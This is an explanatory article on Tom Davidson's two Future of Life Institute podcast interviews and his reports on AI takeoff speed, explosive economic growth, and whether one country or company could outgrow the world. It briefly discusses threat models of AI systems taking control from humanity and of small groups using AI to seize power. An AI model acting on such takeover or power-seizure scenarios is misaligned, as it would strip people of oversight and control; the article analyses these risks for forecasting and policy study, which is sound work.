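# Tom Davidson on the Future of Life Institute podcast: how fast AI could automate the economy

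## The two interviews and the reports behind them

Tom Davidson is a researcher who studies how fast artificial intelligence (AI) could take over the mental work that people do. He thinks AI could go from being able to do a fifth of that work to being able to do all of it in only a few years. The country or, less probably, the company that controls the AI at that point could then dominate the world economy. He has made this case at length in written reports and more accessibly in two interviews on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies.

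Davidson studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, taught science at a comprehensive school in East London, and then worked as a data scientist at an education technology startup, as Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, said on its podcast in May 2023. By then he was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, where his main job was to work out when AI might transform the world. By 2025 he was a senior research fellow at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, and he still held that post in November 2026. He has also been a research scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to his Forethought staff page, *Tom Davidson*.

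### The interviews

Gus Docker, the host of the Future of Life Institute podcast, has interviewed Davidson twice. The first interview, *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy*, came out on 8 September 2023 and lasts more than an hour and fifty minutes. It covers how AI could quickly automate most cognitive work, including AI research, and why that would be risky. Most of the interview is about economics: why impressive test scores haven't yet led to large economic effects, how Davidson models the speed of automation, what might slow it down, and whether financial markets expect it. The longest chapter, at about sixteen minutes, is on a three-year takeoff. Another twelve minutes are on how far AI could progress without more computing power, a question that would take up much of Davidson's later work.

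The second interview, the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, came out on 17 July 2025 and lasts a little under two hours. It is mainly about how a small group of people might use AI to seize power illegitimately. About eighteen minutes in the middle cover economics, with eleven on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world and seven on whether one company could.

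Davidson's main worry changed between the two interviews. In the spring of 2023 he was mostly afraid of the AI systems themselves. He told Rodriguez that he put the chance of AI taking control from humanity by 2070 at close to 20%, up from a bit above 10% a year earlier. In 2025 he told Docker that he had lately been working on the danger that the people who control AI will take over.

The forecast about speed matters to both worries. If AI systems go from well below human ability to well above it within a year or so, people have very little time to notice that something is wrong with them and fix it. And if AI research speeds up sharply once AI does the research, then a company that gets there three months before its rivals could spend those three months pulling far ahead. Davidson made that second argument to Docker in 2025, and it is the main thing that ties the two interviews together.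 (Without a fast takeoff, a three-month lead is just a three-month lead.)

Davidson does not seem to have given the podcast a third interview. He does not appear in Play Podcasts' *Future of Life Institute Podcast*, a dated list that covers November 2025 to 12 June 2026, and the guest on the episode of 2 December 2026 was Anthony Aguirre. Davidson gives more recent views on Forethought's own podcast. In its 18 November episode, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he and his colleague James Tillman discuss what might stop AI from rapidly improving itself.

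The two FLI interviews are not equally well documented. FLI's page for the 2023 interview has a one-sentence summary and a list of chapters with starting times, but no transcript. The closest printed substitute is the interview with Rodriguez four months earlier, which covers many of the same topics and has a full transcript. A remark in that interview is good evidence of what Davidson thought that year, but it doesn't show what he said to Docker.

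The 2025 interview has a transcript because another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, re-ran it in full that August as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. The transcript is machine-generated, and the page has mistakes. The introduction places Davidson at a "Foresight Center for AI Strategy", while Docker says Forethought a few minutes later. The show notes list "distributed control" among the main ways to carry out a coup with AI, but Davidson recommends it as a protection against coups. The passage on economic growth has no mistakes as obvious as these, but its numbers and the steps of its argument are still safer to rely on than its exact wording.

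### The reports

In both interviews Davidson was largely summarising written work, and the written work is where he defends his assumptions. Four reports matter most here:

- *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Davidson asks whether AI could make the world economy grow far faster than it ever has.
- *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asks how long it would take to get from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it.
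- *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025, with Daniel Eth). They ask whether AI that does its own research and development (R&D) would improve faster and faster, even if nobody gave it more computer chips.
- *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025, with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar). They ask how a small group could use AI to seize power, and what would prevent it.

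Rodriguez explained "explosive" in the first title as the world economy growing something like ten times faster than it has over the last century. To illustrate this, Davidson described all the technological change since about 1970 happening in five years instead of fifty, including the move from slow, clumsy early computers to modern laptops and the improvements in manufacturing, farming and medicine.

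The reports build on one another. In 2021 Davidson asked what would happen to growth if AI could replace human workers across the economy, and in the 2023 report he asked how suddenly AI might become able to do so. The 2023 report was his best-known work at the time of the first interview, and it is the only one named in his contributor's note a month later, Journal of Democracy's *Tom Davidson*. The paper with Eth focuses on one part of the 2023 report, the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. The report on coups asks who would control the resulting AI. Davidson gave several interviews about it in 2025, including the one with Docker and one with Daniel Filan that August, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

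Some of what Davidson said to Docker got its written treatment only afterwards. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* came out on 20 August 2025, about five weeks after the interview in which he had sketched the argument aloud. Earlier that month he and Tom Houlden had published an estimate of how quick and how large a software intelligence explosion would be. In September 2026 he followed with a piece on whether a shortage of data would prevent an intelligence explosion. (His answer is in the title: it won't, but it will slow one down.)

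### The basic concepts

Davidson's forecasts use a handful of terms in a precise way, and a good deal hangs on the definitions.

Cognitive tasks are the tasks that people do with their minds rather than their bodies. Davidson weights each one by its economic value in 2020. Suppose that employers in a small economy spent $100 million on cognitive work that year, including $12 million on bookkeeping and $8 million on answering customers' emails. An AI that could do only those two tasks would count as able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, however many other tasks there are. Using 2020 values keeps the weights from changing as AI lowers prices. Once AI makes bookkeeping nearly free, employers will spend much less on it, so if the weights followed current spending, bookkeeping would count for almost nothing just when AI could do it.

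A single workplace, and sometimes a single job, can involve both cognitive and physical work. Davidson gave Rodriguez the example of an AI company. Someone there may have to carry computer chips into a data centre and stack them, which is physical work. But people can do most of the work of improving AI on a laptop, so it counts as cognitive. This is a large part of why he expects AI to automate AI research early.

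AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as people can. It doesn't need a body, so an AI that could do every job people do remotely from a computer would be close to AGI even if no robot could change a bed. An AI that wrote better software than any engineer but couldn't be trusted to negotiate a contract would not be AGI.

AI takeoff is the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100% of them. In the small economy above, takeoff begins when AI can handle the bookkeeping and the emails, and it ends when AI can handle all $100 million worth. AI is therefore already a serious economic force when takeoff begins, and a short takeoff could follow decades of slow progress towards the first 20%.

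Effective compute is Davidson's measure of what goes into making AI better. "Compute" is the usual word in the field for computing power, and effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

effective compute = computing power × efficiency of algorithms

If a company buys ten times as many chips, and its researchers also find a training method that gets the same result from a third of the computation, its effective compute rises thirtyfold. Because the two gains multiply, a company can make progress without any new chips. Davidson told Rodriguez that threefold gains in efficiency are "run-of-the-mill" and turn up at several levels of the software. One might come from a better algorithm, and another from making the same algorithm run better on the hardware. Together, two such gains have the same effect as nine times as many chips.

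The software intelligence explosion in the title of the 2025 paper is the extreme case of this. Computing power stays fixed while AI does the research that makes algorithms more efficient. The better algorithms make the AI better at research, and each round of improvement comes sooner than the last. One of the main disputes about Davidson's forecasts is whether this would happen, or whether improvements would get harder to find faster than the AI got better at finding them. According to Forethought's description of the episode with Tillman, an explosion of this kind would be faster than one that needed new chips and factories, and harder to govern.

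### Arrival, takeoff and adoption

The three-year takeoff Davidson talked about in 2023 referred to how long takeoff would last, not when AGI would arrive, so he was not predicting AGI by 2026. The interview covers the two questions in separate chapters, one on takeoff in three years and another, half an hour later, titled "Hard to avoid AGI by 2060".

The two are compatible. If, to use invented dates, AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2040 and all of them in 2043, AGI would have taken a long time to arrive, but takeoff would still have been short. If both dates were ten years earlier, AGI would arrive much sooner, but takeoff would still last three years. Somebody could therefore agree with Davidson about the length of takeoff and think he is wildly wrong about the date of AGI, or the other way round.

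Takeoff is defined by what AI *could* readily automate. How soon businesses adopt what AI can do is deliberately left out. In the invented example, AI can do all cognitive work in 2043, but many firms might still be paying people to do it in 2050, because of regulation or habit, or because reorganising a company is slow and unpleasant.

Such delays can be very long. In another 80,000 Hours interview, the economist Michael Webb described a case in which ninety years passed between the invention of full automation and its full adoption within a single company, even though that company had a monopoly and could do more or less as it liked.

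Slow adoption is weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because firms may keep their bookkeepers even if AI can keep books. But a fast takeoff wouldn't by itself produce the economic consequences Davidson describes. His claims about growth and economic power, such as someone coming to dominate world output, depend on people using AI on a vast scale outside the laboratory. For much of the economy, that also means building robots and factories.

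Davidson has complained about people conflating such questions. In *Updates from METR report*, written in November 2026 about new evidence on how much AI was speeding up AI research, Davidson (2026) separated the conclusion that AI will soon do all of AI research from the conclusion that progress will then accelerate until AI far surpasses people. He thought the evidence supported the first strongly and the second only moderately. The second could be false even if the first is true, because AI could take over the research and then find each new improvement harder to make than the one before.

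## From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in about three years

Davidson's median forecast in 2023 was that takeoff would last about three years. He had made the case for it before he talked to Docker, first to Rodriguez in 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world* and then in the final version of his report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). To forecast the length of takeoff, he estimated how much harder it is to build AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them, and how fast AI developers would close that gap.

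The forecast doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared it to skiing down Mount Everest, because the slope is continuous but steep enough to be terrifying.

### What counts as "readily automate"

Davidson counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their work around the AI, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. An AI that could handle insurance claims only after the insurer spent five years rebuilding its databases would not count.

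In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says AI can "readily automate" a task only if there is also enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, there must be enough chips for AI to write more than a billion equally useful ones. He also counts the thinking in physical jobs as cognitive work, which includes a plumber diagnosing a leak but not turning the wrench.

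He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. One success, such as driverless vehicles, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of that went to workers, so AI that did a fifth of their work could add roughly $10 trillion a year. The Davidson report put AI at the time at under 1%. After trying GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model that spring, he told Rodriguez that 10% might be possible within a year if people put in the work to apply it.

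### How much compute AGI would take

The model measures computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as adding two numbers. It assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, if experts had a few years to work out how to use it. Davidson's best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP, about a trillion times as much as the largest language models with published figures had used. He took this estimate from Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy report that used comparisons with biology to estimate what AGI would require.

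The model is "compute-centric" because it assumes that every new idea in AI, such as a better algorithm, reduces the computation needed to reach AGI. Someone who thinks AGI needs an entirely different approach, and that 2020 methods could not have produced it with any amount of computation, should reject the model for this reason.

Davidson's best guess is that AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would require 10³² FLOP, and that AI that can do all of them would require 10,000 times as much. The length of takeoff is the time it takes to cross this gap, which he thought could plausibly be anywhere from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold.

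### Spending, chips and algorithms

A training run is the computation, often lasting months, in which a model learns from data. For the largest run, Davidson splits the computing power in effective compute into how much computation a dollar buys and how many dollars the developer spends:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

He expects all three to grow faster once investors and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth, which in his best-guess scenario happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. From then on, world spending on computation doubles about every three years. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest run triples each year until it reaches a ceiling. FLOP per dollar doubles about every three years at first, then faster, and the efficiency of algorithms doubles about every 2.2 years.

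If people do all the research, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the chips. At those rates, the 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years to cross.

The growth figures in the 80,000 Hours interview are higher, because there Davidson started from the trends of the previous decade. He said effective compute had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate a 10,000-fold gap takes four years. With AI helping to improve chips and algorithms, he thought growth could easily reach thirtyfold a year, and then it takes about 2.7:

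years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth) = log 10,000 ÷ log 30 ≈ 2.7

The tenfold figure looks a bit high. Davidson said that spending on the largest runs had tripled each year, the price of computation had halved every two and a half years, and the computation needed to reach a given score at recognising images had halved about every fifteen months. Together, those trends multiply to about sevenfold a year. In a note added to the transcript, he said that growth for large language models had been more like sixfold. At that rate, closing the same gap would take just over five years without any help from AI.

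### When AI joins the research

The eight-year estimate assumes that companies build better and better AI but use it only for demonstrations. In practice, they would use it to work on chips and algorithms.

Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in designing algorithms. The researchers who used to do those tasks move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human effort and research goes at least twice as fast. AI can also do far more of its own half than people ever did, because companies can run so many copies. That helps, but only up to a point, since the work that still needs people holds everything else back. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI labour could add another factor of four here, for a total of eight. If AI does a fraction *x* of the tasks, the speed-up in his simplified version of the model lies between

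1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³

The power of three reflects his guess about how well extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. One of the main disputes about the forecast is how strong such bottlenecks are. Automating 20% of the tasks, early in takeoff, speeds research up 1.25 to 2 times, and automating 75%, near the end, speeds it up 4 to 64 times.

Faster research increases effective compute, which can be used to train AI that does more of the research. The economy has a similar loop, in which AI raises output and so provides more money to spend on chips and training. Davidson put both loops into a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. The research organisation Epoch AI coded it and ran the experiments. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduces a website where anyone can try other inputs.

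In the simulation, modeling human investment more carefully lengthened takeoff from eight years to about twelve. Adding AI's contribution then cut it to about five, with every input set to Davidson's best guess.

Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing the inputs at random from the ranges he thought plausible. The three-year figure comes from the median run, in which takeoff lasted 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

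The median is below five years for two reasons. First, some draws combined a low requirement for AGI with a wide gap, which would have meant that AI could already do much more than it actually could. The team redrew those, which shrank the typical gap to about 2,000-fold. Second, the runs allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

Davidson then adjusted the results using his own judgement. He gave more weight to a sudden jump in ability, which would shorten takeoff, and to ordinary delays in gathering data and putting AI to use, which would lengthen it. His median stayed at three years, but his range was wider, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20. He thought takeoff had about a one in five chance of lasting more than ten years, and about the same chance of lasting less than one.

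### Why AI research comes first

Davidson told Rodriguez that when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy, it may already be able to do 40% or 50% of the tasks in AI research and development. By the formula above, research would then be going at least 1.7 to 2 times as fast before takeoff began.

He gave several reasons in the 80,000 Hours interview. AI researchers understand their own work better than anyone else's, so they know where AI could help. They don't have to find customers or wait until a product is polished, and they face less regulation than, say, a hospital. Much of their work is writing code, which suits language models because they have so many examples to learn from. The work is also very expensive. If a company pays a research engineer $500,000 a year, doubling that person's output is worth far more than doubling a typical office worker's.

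These are good reasons to expect AI research to be ahead of the average job, but they don't establish that it will be ahead by a factor of two or more. Davidson offered the 40% to 50% figure as a "maybe".

### AGI by 2040, 2043 or 2060

The chapter "Hard to avoid AGI by 2060" in the first Docker interview lasts less than two minutes, and the Future of Life Institute page doesn't give the argument. In the report, though, Davidson wrote that his research had made him think AGI by 2060 was more likely, and that avoiding it would probably take both a very high compute requirement for AGI and a narrow gap.

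If the compute required for AGI is held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner, because AI can start helping earlier. Suppose AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP. If the gap is a millionfold, AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work arrives at 10³⁰ FLOP and can help with everything that remains. If the gap is only tenfold, that AI doesn't arrive until 10³⁵ FLOP, so people have to do nearly all the work without it.

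The median date for AGI in the simulations is 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors, mainly because Davidson's model includes the help from earlier AI. A fifth of the runs hadn't reached AGI by 2070, so on the simulations' inputs, AGI by 2060 is likely but far from certain.

The remark fits better with a lower requirement. By May 2023, Davidson had come to think that 10³⁶ was too high, largely because of GPT-4. When he reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹, the median date moved to 2033, and 90% of the runs reached AGI by the end of 2054.

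Davidson gave Rodriguez an even earlier date, saying he found it hard to imagine the world reaching 2040 without AGI. He thought it really likely that by 2030 AI would be either very profitable or a serious help with AI research. Profits would attract investment, and better research would speed up progress. The 2060 remark is compatible with this because it gives a date by which AGI would be hard to avoid, whereas 2043 is the date by which it has an even chance of arriving.

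### Getting more from a model that already exists

Three months after Davidson and Docker discussed AI progress without more compute, Davidson and three co-authors published *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). They studied one form of that progress by asking how much developers can improve a model after its main training run.

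They sorted the techniques into five types. Developers can give a model tools such as a web browser, or write better prompts. They can build software around it that organises its work, including software that turns it into an agent. They can also have it produce many answers and pick the best, or prepare better data for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training.

To compare such different techniques, the paper converts each improvement into an equivalent amount of training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores 50% on a test, and a technique raises the score to 60%. The paper estimates the compute *C′* that an otherwise similar model would need to score 60% without the technique. The "compute-equivalent gain" is *C′/C*. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much on that test as training with five times the compute.

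Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some were above 20:

| Technique | Gain on the tests where it helped most | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | more than 20 | about 0.1% | the same |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many tests | none | up to 10 times |
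| Generating 100 answers and having a second model pick the best | more than 26 | about 0.05% | about 200 times |

The tool-using model in the table, Toolformer, had 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, at arithmetic and factual questions, but it was no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on results in other people's papers rather than on their own experiments. Those papers may have used tests that favored the technique, and the researchers had little confidence in any single estimate. A high gain can also mean that extra training does little for that test. The figures are also dated, since they describe GPT-3 and other models of the early 2020s. Even in 2023, the researchers found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in newer models.

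Still, the paper supports one part of the takeoff forecast, that AI can improve a good deal without new chips or another huge training run. The takeoff report includes a version of this idea, in which developers can make up for a smaller training run by giving the AI more time to think. This brings the best-guess date for AGI forward by about five years.

These gains don't count directly towards crossing the gap, because the gap is about *all* cognitive tasks and a calculator helps with only a few of them. If a twentyfold gain applied to all of them, it would cover about a third of a 10,000-fold gap on a logarithmic scale.

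### How wide is the gap?

Davidson stressed this assumption when he explained the model to Rodriguez, because so much depends on it. By then his best guess was about 3,000-fold, below the report's 10,000-fold. He said all the evidence for it was limited.

The evidence for a narrow gap comes mostly from brain size. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average. Davidson, "extrapolating heroically", estimated that a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which seems like more than enough to get from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. A comparable increase in the size of an AI model would take 10 to 100 times as much effective compute.

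The way jobs are organised also suggests a narrow gap. Davidson said the parts of his own work were so interconnected that he couldn't hand a fifth of it to GPT-4. An AI that understood his job well enough to take over that fifth might be close to doing all of it.

Experience with language models suggests a wider gap. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Having used both, Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more increases of that size, or a roughly 100,000-fold increase in total. The gap could be wider still if some tasks can be learned only through training in which the AI works for weeks or months before getting feedback.

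Much of the disagreement is about whether intelligence is a single general ability. If AI gets better at everything together, as the brain comparison assumes, it will be able to do the hardest tasks soon after the easy ones. If its abilities are uneven, the hardest tasks could take much longer. An AI might write excellent emails and still be unable to run a factory, because the workers there never wrote down what they know. It might drive well 99% of the time, which is too unreliable to be useful. Davidson expected a fair amount of unevenness, so his best guess was far above what the brain comparison implies.

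With the growth rates from the 80,000 Hours interview, the width of the gap changes the length of takeoff as follows:

| Gap | Years at tenfold growth a year | Years at thirtyfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3,000-fold | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 10,000-fold | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 100,000,000-fold | 8.0 | 5.4 |

The table probably understates the difference, because growth is unlikely to stay constant. A company can cross much of a narrow gap by buying a bigger share of the world's chips, but it can't keep increasing its share for long enough to cross a wide one. Davidson calculates that, without help from AI, a 100-fold gap takes two to three years to cross and a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight. But he thinks even a wide gap could close very quickly if AI research is among the first 20% of tasks that AI can do.

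The width of the gap ranks second in the report among the factors that matter most for takeoff speed, after the total compute that AGI requires. The two are closely connected because the gap can't be wider than the distance from today's AI to AGI, so it has to be fairly narrow if AGI is near. The median takeoff in the simulations falls from 2.9 years to 1.7 with the lower requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP. Davidson told Rodriguez that many AI companies seemed to expect AGI in the 2020s or early 2030s. He said that if they were right, takeoff would probably last less than three years, and one or two years might be the most likely.

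## Whether one country or company could outgrow the world

A takeoff of one or two years would give countries and companies that fell behind very little time to catch up. In 2025 Docker asked Davidson whether the leader could then outgrow the rest of the world, that is, produce more than everyone else combined and eventually almost everything. Davidson thought one country plausibly could. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said the US would very likely pass 90% of world output if it kept exclusive control of AI smarter than people.

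That is far from certain. The US would have to stay ahead in AI, keep its hold on the supply of chips, and stop other countries from building AI as good as its own. Davidson saw its controls on chip exports to China as the beginning of this. He also expected the gap between the leader and everyone else to widen, partly because the cost of developing AI was tripling every year. He expected projects that cost a trillion dollars. At the time, the world made less than a trillion dollars' worth of computer chips a year, so there would be room for only one or two such projects.

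### From a quarter of world output to more than half

The argument starts with wages. The US produces about 25% of world output, and about half of world output goes to workers. Davidson expects AI and robots to become better than people at every economic task, and employers would then pay for AI instead of workers. If US companies own the AI, that money would go to them. He told Docker he would be very surprised if this didn't raise the US share of world output above 50%.

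The arithmetic is closer than that suggests. Suppose world output stays the same size, and US companies capture a fraction *f* of what the rest of the world produces:

US share = 25% + *f* × 75%

The US would have to capture a third of the rest of the world's output to reach 50% of world output. If it captured half, which is the share that now goes to wages, it would have 62.5%. Davidson put cognitive work alone at 30% of output or more. Capturing 30% would leave the US at 47.5%, just short of a majority.

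The lower figure may be the relevant one, because Davidson conceded that China is well ahead in physical robots. If Chinese robots replace the world's builders and cleaners, the US can't count on receiving the money that now goes to those workers as wages.

Even the 47.5% figure depends on US companies collecting every dollar that employers used to pay for cognitive work. If several AI companies compete for customers, they will have to charge less, and the customers will keep the difference. But the calculation also leaves out growth. If AI made the US economy grow much faster than the others, the US could pass 50% without taking income from anyone.

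Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) bases the argument on growth. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. The US now produces one dollar for every three produced elsewhere, so if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce eight for every three, or about 72% of the total. The same increase would take China from about 20% to two thirds. The comparison illustrates such a rise but is weak evidence that one will happen, because Britain took four centuries and other countries still produced 92% of world output at the end.

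### Why a lead could keep growing

The second step is meant to take the leader from just over half to more than 90%. It depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies growing at the same rate stay the same relative size. If the US economy is ten times as large as the UK's and both grow at 3% a year, it will still be ten times as large in a century. Under superexponential growth, an economy grows faster as it gets larger, so the larger economy's relative lead increases. Davidson's example was a US economy that doubles in 10 years while the UK's takes 20. If each keeps its rate, the US economy will go from 10 times the size of the UK's to about 14 times after one decade and 20 times after two. If both economies keep speeding up, the gap will widen even faster.

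For the graphs in the Forethought essay, he used a hyperbolic equation, in which *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *k* is a constant and *t* is time:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here the growth rate is always *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. (Output also becomes infinite at a finite date, which can't happen, so the equation can only describe a limited period.)

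In another of his examples, one country's output is 50% larger than another's. At 3% growth, that is a lead of about 14 years. If both countries then follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the other country, or more than 99% of their combined output.

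Davidson expects growth to speed up like this because people could use extra output to buy more AI and robots, whose labour would raise output further. Today, they can't simply buy more workers.

### The evidence from history

Davidson told Docker that growth had been superexponential for most of history, and gave these rough figures:

| Period | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 10,000 years |
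| 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years |
| Around 1400 | 300 years |
| Recent times | 30 years |

The claim comes from Davidson's earlier *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which used a series in which world growth passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At those rates, the economy doubles in about 2,300, 230 and 23 years. The early numbers are very rough. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary he published the same month, put the doubling time ten thousand years ago at about 3,000 years, three times the figure he gave Docker.

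His explanation is a feedback loop. People had ideas, such as better ways to farm, that produced more food. The extra food supported more people, who had more ideas. Ideas are especially powerful because any number of people can use the same one. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it can copy every factory and double its output. If it also improves its technology, each factory produces more, so output more than doubles.

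The loop broke around 1880, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they got richer. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, with AI systems taking the place of people.

In 2021 Davidson gave at least a 10% chance that this would cause "explosive growth" by 2100, which he defined as 30% annual growth in world output. He multiplied a more than 30% chance that good enough AI would arrive in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it would have this effect. Economists were much more doubtful. In the survey he cited, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average below 5% a year for the rest of the century. Davidson pointed out that the survey had shown them growth figures only from 1900 on and hadn't asked them to consider advanced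 AI.

Ben Garfinkel made the main challenge to the historical claim in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He went through the data on growth before modern times and found most of it extremely unreliable. One influential set of estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seemed to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a one-off jump fitted the evidence at least as well. This matters for Davidson because a single past jump is a much weaker reason to expect another than ten thousand years of acceleration would be.

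Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed in his reply that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to rely on, but he thought the better data after 1500 still favoured continuous acceleration. The economist David Roodman, whose model of long-run growth was the starting point for Davidson's report, conceded more. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman wrote that growth may well have sped up in separate episodes. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. He added that separate jumps in the past don't rule out another one.

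Davidson had already accepted part of this in 2021, when he wrote that growth might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE, though he still thought the feedback loop had mattered. His best independent evidence came from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been cut off from one another. The more people a region had in 10,000 BCE, the more advanced its technology was in 1500, without exception. The loop would produce this pattern, but five regions is a very small sample, and Davidson noted that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

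Extending such a curve into the future has gone wrong before. According to Open Philanthropy, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population in 1960 and projected, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite in 2026. The projection failed because people stopped having more children as output rose.

The argument about AI doesn't depend entirely on ancient history, though. Davidson also took standard models of growth since 1900 and assumed that machines could replace workers, and many of the models then implied explosive growth. If the early data are worthless, he loses the evidence that the loop has worked before, but he still has a theoretical reason to expect it. His argument depends most on AI and robots replacing people in nearly everything, because any essential work that still needed people could hold growth back. In the 2025 essay he acknowledged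 that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### Trade, copying and catching up

The example of the US and the UK assumes each country grows on its own, but in the Forethought essay Davidson also considered trade. If the US had 25% of world output and all other countries traded freely, their 75% would act as one larger economy and outgrow the US. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before the second step can work. A group of countries could also pass this threshold together. By his figures, the US, the European Union, Japan, the UK, Canada and Australia already produce slightly more than half.

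No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print them. Davidson imagined that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still be ahead, and it would soon recover if its economy doubled every year. He thought it more likely that a leader would cut its ties gradually or use the threat of leaving to get better terms.

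The objection Davidson took most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the US for decades by adopting existing technology. AI techniques also spread easily. He wrote that OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its reasoning model o1 alone made similar systems much easier to build.

The leading country's own companies would have strong reasons to help technology spread. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US. To make the most money from its AI, a US company would sell it to, say, German manufacturers, who would use it to build new kinds of robots in Germany. For the US to outgrow the world, its government would have to ban many of these sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson thought this would take a large, well-coordinated effort. He thought the most likely version was the US and its allies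 extending their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

This is much more cautious than what he had told Docker. In the interview, he assumed that the US could keep its AI to itself and concluded that the US would very likely pass 90%. In the essay, he treated that assumption as the hardest part of the argument and was "pretty unsure" whether the US or a US-led group would reach that level.

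Some readers thought Davidson had become too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter argued that people copy technology at human speed, so if AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, its rivals would take months to understand a product that was already obsolete. Davidson replied that the rivals would have AI to help them copy. But he granted that if progress was fast enough, a six-month lead might leave the rivals' AI too weak to keep up. He thought they could still catch up later if AI progress slowed while the leader was still years from finishing its new factories.

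Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, objected that economic dominance might not let a country control others. The US economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the US can't dictate to either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. He replied that outgrowing the rest of the world would bring a technological lead that might eventually overcome nuclear deterrence, though he called this more speculative. Until then, a country could produce 90% of the world's output and still be unable to control the rest of the world.

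### Could one company do it?

Docker found it much harder to believe that a single company could outgrow the world. Davidson agreed it would be "a lot harder" but called it "surprisingly plausible".

Davidson's scenario starts with one company automating AI research before its rivals. The company improves its AI very quickly, then outbids everyone else for chips. Because its AI can do far more mental work than all the world's people, the company controls almost all of the world's cognitive labour. Payments for cognitive labour make up 30% to 50% of world output today.

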